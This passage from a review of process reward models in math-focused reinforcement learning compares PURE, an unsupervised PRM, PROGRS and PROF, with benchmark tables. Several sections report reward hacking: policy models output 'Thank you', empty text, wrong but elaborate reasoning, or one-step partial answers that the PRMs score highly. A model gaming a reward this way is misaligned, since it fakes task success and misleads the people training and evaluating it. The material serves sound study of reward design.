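| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The PRM alone did about as well as answer checks, without using any answers, and runs with a PRM needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH. The mixture did best for all three models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of its 5-point lead over answer checks comes from the 40-problem AMC 2023, where the mixture scored 82.5% and answer checks scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture's lead averages only 0.6 points for this model, compared with about 3.5 points for the other two.

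These results also come from the best version saved during each run. PRM-only training eventually failed in every experiment. In one run, the PRM's reward kept rising after update 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy model had learned to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or nothing. The PRM scores each step without information about whether more steps follow, so it may give a harmless opening a high score even when the solution ends there.

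Answer checks on 800 problems prevented this failure in the main experiments, and they may matter more than the choice between sum and minimum. In *Logs of PURE*, the project's published training records, training with sums was stable once the team used answers for all 8,000 problems. That model averaged 51.2%, compared with 50.9% for the corresponding mixture in the team's comparison of data sizes. The minimum therefore seems most useful when few answers are available.

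### A PRM trained without labels

In May 2026, a team at the Swiss university EPFL used PURE to compare two PRMs that differ in their source of supervision. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes how the team trained one of them without human step labels or known answers. The method starts with a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and a solution to check. To test the hypothesis that the first error is in step $j$, it writes a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after step $j$. It then adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the language model gives to these signs:

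$$S(j)=\log p_j^{-}+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^{+}$$

Under the hypothesis that the solution has no error, every step gets a plus sign. Suppose the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.95, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70 after the four flamingo steps. The hypothesis of an error in step 2 scores $\log(0.95\times0.60)$, or −0.56, while the hypothesis of no error scores −1.84. The method therefore selects step 2, which is the correct location.

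To make these judgements more reliable, the team puts about 13 solutions into one prompt, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. The team then trains a PRM, built on the same language model, to propose error positions with a high joint score. A penalty discourages trivial verdicts, such as calling nearly every solution correct.

For comparison, the team trained a supervised PRM from the same base model on the same PRM800K solutions, using the human labels. It then used both PRMs to train three policy models, with three runs for most combinations. The table shows the average of the published accuracies on MATH, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. Mixtures again use answer checks for 10% of the problems. An asterisk means at least one run collapsed, so the team tested the last usable version saved before the collapse.

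| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 47.7 | 52.6 | 43.2 |
| Supervised PRM | Collapsed early | Collapsed early | 45.8* |
| Supervised PRM and some answer checks | 47.2* | Collapsed early | 46.5* |
| Unsupervised PRM | 48.6* | 54.3 | 47.3 |
| Unsupervised PRM and some answer checks | 48.2* | 54.1 | 47.2 |

Training with the unsupervised PRM matched or beat training with answer checks for all three policy models, and both Qwen2.5-Math models completed training with it without reward hacking. Adding answer checks to its reward brought no gain. With the supervised PRM, answer checks did not reliably prevent collapse, and in one run with the 1.5B model, reward hacking began earlier with them than without them. This weakens Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that checking a tenth of the problems is enough.

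With Qwen2.5-7B, both PRMs eventually gave high rewards to useless output. Under the supervised PRM, the policy model began writing empty or nearly empty responses after about 30 updates, and these still received a reward of about 0.65 after the collapse. Under the unsupervised PRM, the failure came after about 100 updates, and the output looked more sensible. When asked for the sum of the solutions to $|2n-7|=3$, the model correctly split the equation into $2n-7=3$ and $2n-7=-3$, then stopped, and the PRM gave this response 0.99. The minimum rule prevents a model from increasing its reward by adding steps, but it gives full credit to a single correct step that leaves the problem unsolved.

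To check whether the difference came from the labels or the training procedure, the EPFL team trained another PRM in the ordinary supervised way on labels from the unsupervised PRM. With this PRM, the policy model no longer wrote empty responses, but it learned to put a whole solution into one long step, which leaves the PRM no separate steps to judge. The labels therefore seem to affect which kind of reward hacking occurs, though it is unclear why the human labels were easier to exploit.

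In these results, the PRM that was better at finding errors was not safer to train against. The unsupervised PRM averages about 48 on ProcessBench. Cheng and colleagues' PRM, trained on human labels, scores 57.5 but failed in every PRM-only experiment. The two PRMs have different base models, so this is not a controlled comparison.

### Training against Skywork's and Qwen's PRMs

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using either Skywork's 1.5B PRM or Qwen's 7B PRM as the only reward. In both cases the reward rose above 0.8 while accuracy stayed at or below 4%. The policy model learned to write elaborate but wrong reasoning when trained with Skywork's PRM, and almost nothing when trained with Qwen's.

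These failures fit what the two scores appear to measure. Tiwari and colleagues treat Skywork's score as an estimate of the chance of success, which a policy model can raise by writing text that resembles a promising solution. They treat Qwen's score as a check for errors and take the minimum across steps. Near-empty text can score well on this measure because it contains no errors and has fewer steps that could score low. This explanation is less certain for Skywork, whose labelling method is unknown.

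The experiment was also a hard test for any reward. It used a small policy model and only 30 competition problems, which the model could rarely solve, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. The experiment didn't include a comparison run with rewards based on checking answers, and such a run might also have raised accuracy very little. The results show that a high PRM reward can be meaningless, but they don't show that these PRMs are useless for training stronger models on more suitable problems.

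### Combining steps and answers

Later methods use a PRM but limit its influence. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of Qwen's 7B PRM that another team had recalibrated to estimate the chance of success. Their method, PROGRS, adds the PRM's score to the advantage from the answer check. For wrong solutions, it first subtracts the average score of the wrong solutions to the same problem. This centring step gives wrong solutions no bonus on average, but still ranks those with higher scores above those with lower scores.

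In one example, the policy model had to maximise a fraction with four variables. It assumed that all four were equal and got 3/4 instead of the correct $(1+\sqrt5)/4$, which is about 0.81. The argument was well organised, and the PRM gave it 0.736. The wrong solutions averaged 0.643, so after centring the bonus was only 0.093.

The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with eight solutions per problem during training.

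| Reward | MATH | AMC 2023 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 68.4 | 48.8 | 14.6 | 31.3 |
| PROGRS | 74.9 | 59.0 | 22.1 | 35.1 |
| PROGRS without centring | 67.8 | 54.0 | 20.2 | 30.8 |

Without centring, the PRM slightly hurt results on MATH and OlympiadBench. Centring subtracts a number from wrong solutions only, which widens the gap between right and wrong ones, much as a larger reward for right answers would. Part of the improvement may therefore come from giving more weight to the answer check. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centring leaves the average training update unchanged and only reduces noise, but that would require subtracting the same number from every solution to a problem. In a comparison with four solutions per problem, subtracting one average from all solutions gave 63.8% on MATH, against 74.1% for PROGRS.

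The gains were less consistent with a 7B policy model. PROGRS scored higher on MATH than a run that used only answer checks (81.5% vs. 77.3%), but lower on AMC 2023 (57.0% vs. 66.0%). The team's efficiency figures count the solutions and tokens generated, but not all the compute used to run the PRM.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, use the PRM only to select training solutions, not to compute the reward. Their method, PROF, generates more solutions than it needs and keeps a subset. Among solutions with the right answer, it keeps those with the highest average step scores. Among those with a wrong answer, it keeps either a random selection or the ones with the lowest scores. It then trains on the remaining solutions with the answer check as the reward. A high PRM score therefore can't give a wrong solution a positive reward. At worst, it removes the solution from training,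 so the solution isn't penalized.

Ye and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude examine the reasoning in 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it found flaws in 26.3% of those with the correct answer. Discarding the half of the correct-answer solutions with the lowest PRM scores removed 65.9% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%, so the filter helped moderately. By these figures, about 18% of the remaining solutions would still be flawed. The team reports that PROF improves both accuracy and reasoning quality, and that it beats its baselines by almost 2% with the same compute. They mainly used Qwen's 7B PRM, but found that the method also works with Skywork's weaker 1.5B PRM.

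Mixing process and outcome rewards does not always help. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares five rewards for training a model with about half a billion parameters. On GSM8K, process rewards alone gave the best accuracy, 63.7%. A mixture of 10% process reward and 90% outcome reward gave the worst, below the outcome reward alone. The comparison uses single runs of a very small model, so it is weak evidence about the best proportions.

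Answer checks can fail as well. In one of Cheng and colleagues' mixed runs, the checker began to accept long, repetitive solutions as correct at update 361, and training collapsed within five updates. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compares a default answer checker with a stricter one in twelve pairs of training runs with Qwen3-4B. When the stricter checker graded both runs, those trained with the default checker finished 55 and 63 percentage points behind their partners in two pairs. In the other ten pairs, the two runs finished within 8 points of each other.
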